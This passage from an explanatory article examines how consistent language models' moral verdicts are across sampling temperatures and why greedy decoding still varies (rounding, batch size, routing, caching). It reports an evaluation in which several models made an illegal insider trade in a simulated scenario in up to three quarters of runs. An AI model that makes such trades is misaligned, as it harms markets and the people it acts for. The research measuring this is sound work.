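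At temperature zero, the wording of replies varied far more than the decisions. Qwen 2.5 repeated its wording exactly on only 17.6% of requests, but all five decision labels matched on about 91%.

### An insider trade at eleven temperatures

The appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes a test in which seven models could make an illegal insider trade in a simulated scenario. The researchers ran each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

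Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the law at every temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 broke it in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke it in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above, and more than half of that rise had happened by 0.3.

DeepSeek's result illustrates critics' worry about greedy decoding. Someone who tested the model only at temperature zero would have concluded that it almost always obeys the law, while users who ran it at 0.6 would have seen an illegal trade about half the time. Mistral's verdicts were divided even at zero, so greedy decoding did not hide that model's instability.

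Pairwise disagreement puts the three studies on one scale. Some entries are ranges because the published averages fit more than one pattern of answers.

| Model | Decision | Two runs disagree, higher temperature | Two runs disagree, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Which reply is better | About 18% (at 1) | 3% to 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Which reply is better | About 19% (at 1) | 9% to 13% |
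| Llama 3.1 8B | Whether to refuse | 13% to 19% (at 1) | 2% to 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Whether to make an illegal trade | 50% (at 0.6) | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | Whether to make an illegal trade | About 42% (at 0.7 and above) | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Whether to make an illegal trade | 36% to 48% (up to 1) | 36% to 48% |

The researchers also repeated whole sets of 300 runs six times. They report that the rate of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between sets, regardless of temperature, and they conclude that lowering the temperature does not reduce this noise floor. Chance alone produces some of this spread. If each run ends in an illegal trade with probability $p$, the rate over $n$ runs has a standard deviation of:

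$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 runs, the standard deviation of a rate is 2.9 points when $p$ is 50% and 1.3 points when it is 5.3%. The highest and lowest of six such rates typically differ by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is 7.3 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The appendix doesn't define "variability". If it means the gap between the highest and lowest rate, 3 to 10 points is roughly what chance would produce. If it means the standard deviation, 10 points is more than three times what chance would produce, and something else must have changed between the sets, such as the load on the servers.

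The rates at temperature zero are better evidence than the spread that greedy verdicts varied. If greedy decoding were exactly repeatable, all 300 runs would have ended the same way, giving a rate of 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's rate was 5.3%, which means that 16 of the 300 runs went against the rest. But going from the higher temperatures to zero cut disagreement by about 80% for DeepSeek and by more than 90% for Qwen, so the idea of a floor on disagreement that temperature can't lower describes only Mistral well.

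None of these tests show how easily a trivial edit would reverse a verdict at temperature zero. The researchers reworded the insider-trading scenario only at temperature 0.7, where Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trades ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on details such as the company's name.

The insider-trading test and the kidney study provide the direct evidence here about moral choices. The insider-trading test used one scenario and models from 2024 and 2025. In the kidney study, five of nine models still gave conflicting choices at temperature zero. The grading and refusal studies are relevant mainly because the same computations produce all these answers.

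### Why greedy runs can differ

Variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Many models calculate in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

- Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

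The result depends on the order of the additions, and a model does an enormous number of additions to compute each score.

Rounding can explain the differences only if something also changes the order of the additions, because the same additions in the same order always round the same way. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most language models, and gets exactly the same result every time.

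According to He, the main cause is the *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. When there are many requests, each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Someone who sends a dilemma at a busy hour and again at a quiet one can get slightly different scores with the same model, prompt and settings.

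Such differences matter only in near-ties, like the one between "eggs" and "butter" in the example from Joshi and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues compared two greedy runs at the point where their texts diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two words' scores differed by 0.125 in the first run and by almost zero in the second, and 0.125 is one rounding step for BF16 scores between 16 and 32. Rounding can therefore reverse a verdict that leads by 0.1 in score, but it is very unlikely to reverse one that leads by 3.

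Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge. Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A one-word verdict ends long before the 103rd token, so it should vary much less often, unless the model finds two verdicts almost equally likely. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has many more chances to reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely.

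Reasoning models varied more than the others when Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the combinations, or almost three problems. For the two models that did not write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was under 2 points. Using much more precise 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation on these problems. Rounding works the same way when a model reasons about a moral dilemma.

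*Mixture-of-experts* models have a further source of variation. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router selects which. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the router makes this choice by calculation rather than at random. On a shared server, though, the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch, because the software may have to balance the load between experts.

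*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines differences that remain even when the server processes each request alone. They come from *prefix caching*, in which the server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The server then has fewer tokens to process at once, which can change the order of the additions. Studies of consistency rerun the same dilemma, which allows the server to reuse saved work, so the first and second runs may differ for this reason alone.

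### Repeatable inference and what it costs

Software can avoid these differences by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. He wrote *batch-invariant* versions of the main calculations, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. The Qwen3 model in this test has a mixture-of-experts design, so routing did not prevent identical outputs.

Making answers exactly repeatable slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that a single request requiring repeatability can also slow down everyone else's. A server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, but adding one that required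 repeatability cut output to about 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. This slowdown may be why, as the paper notes, developers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification and not for serving the public.

Newer methods are designed to keep the ordinary, faster calculations. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, checks it, and redoes any part that fails, but only for requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that their shape stays the same. This works because most of the ordinary calculations give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape.

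Batch-invariant calculations, whose results don't depend on which other requests are processed at the same time, would give two users with the same prompt the same verdict at temperature zero. They would also make close calls harder to detect. At present, a verdict that occasionally flips gives researchers a faint hint that two options are nearly tied, and they would lose that hint.

### Whether users can still choose zero

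Users of some recent reasoning models cannot select greedy decoding. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the temperature of this Anthropic model must be 1 or left unset, and its reasoning is always on. Any other temperature produces an error, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many companies' models.

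OpenAI's models have had similar restrictions. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 because the model supports only 1. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on the forum, users generally can't change the sampling settings of reasoning models, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Researchers can therefore test GPT-5.2's moral verdicts at temperature zero only with its reasoning turned off.

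Researchers who get an error message know that their setting had no effect. But when a model silently ignores the setting, as OpenRouter says Claude Opus 4.7 does, a researcher could report results for temperature zero although every run used the default. This may have happened in the insider-trading test, which lists GPT-5 at all eleven temperatures. If software dropped the setting before it reached the model, all 3,300 of GPT-5's refusals came from the same temperature.

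Users of models with these restrictions get a sampled verdict after sampled reasoning, so whether greedy decoding would hide instability is a hypothetical question for them. Huang's repeated queries at temperature 1 are a better guide to what they will see. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can still set the temperature to zero, but to get the same verdict every time they must also keep the batch size, processors and number format fixed, and make sure caching doesn't change the calculation.
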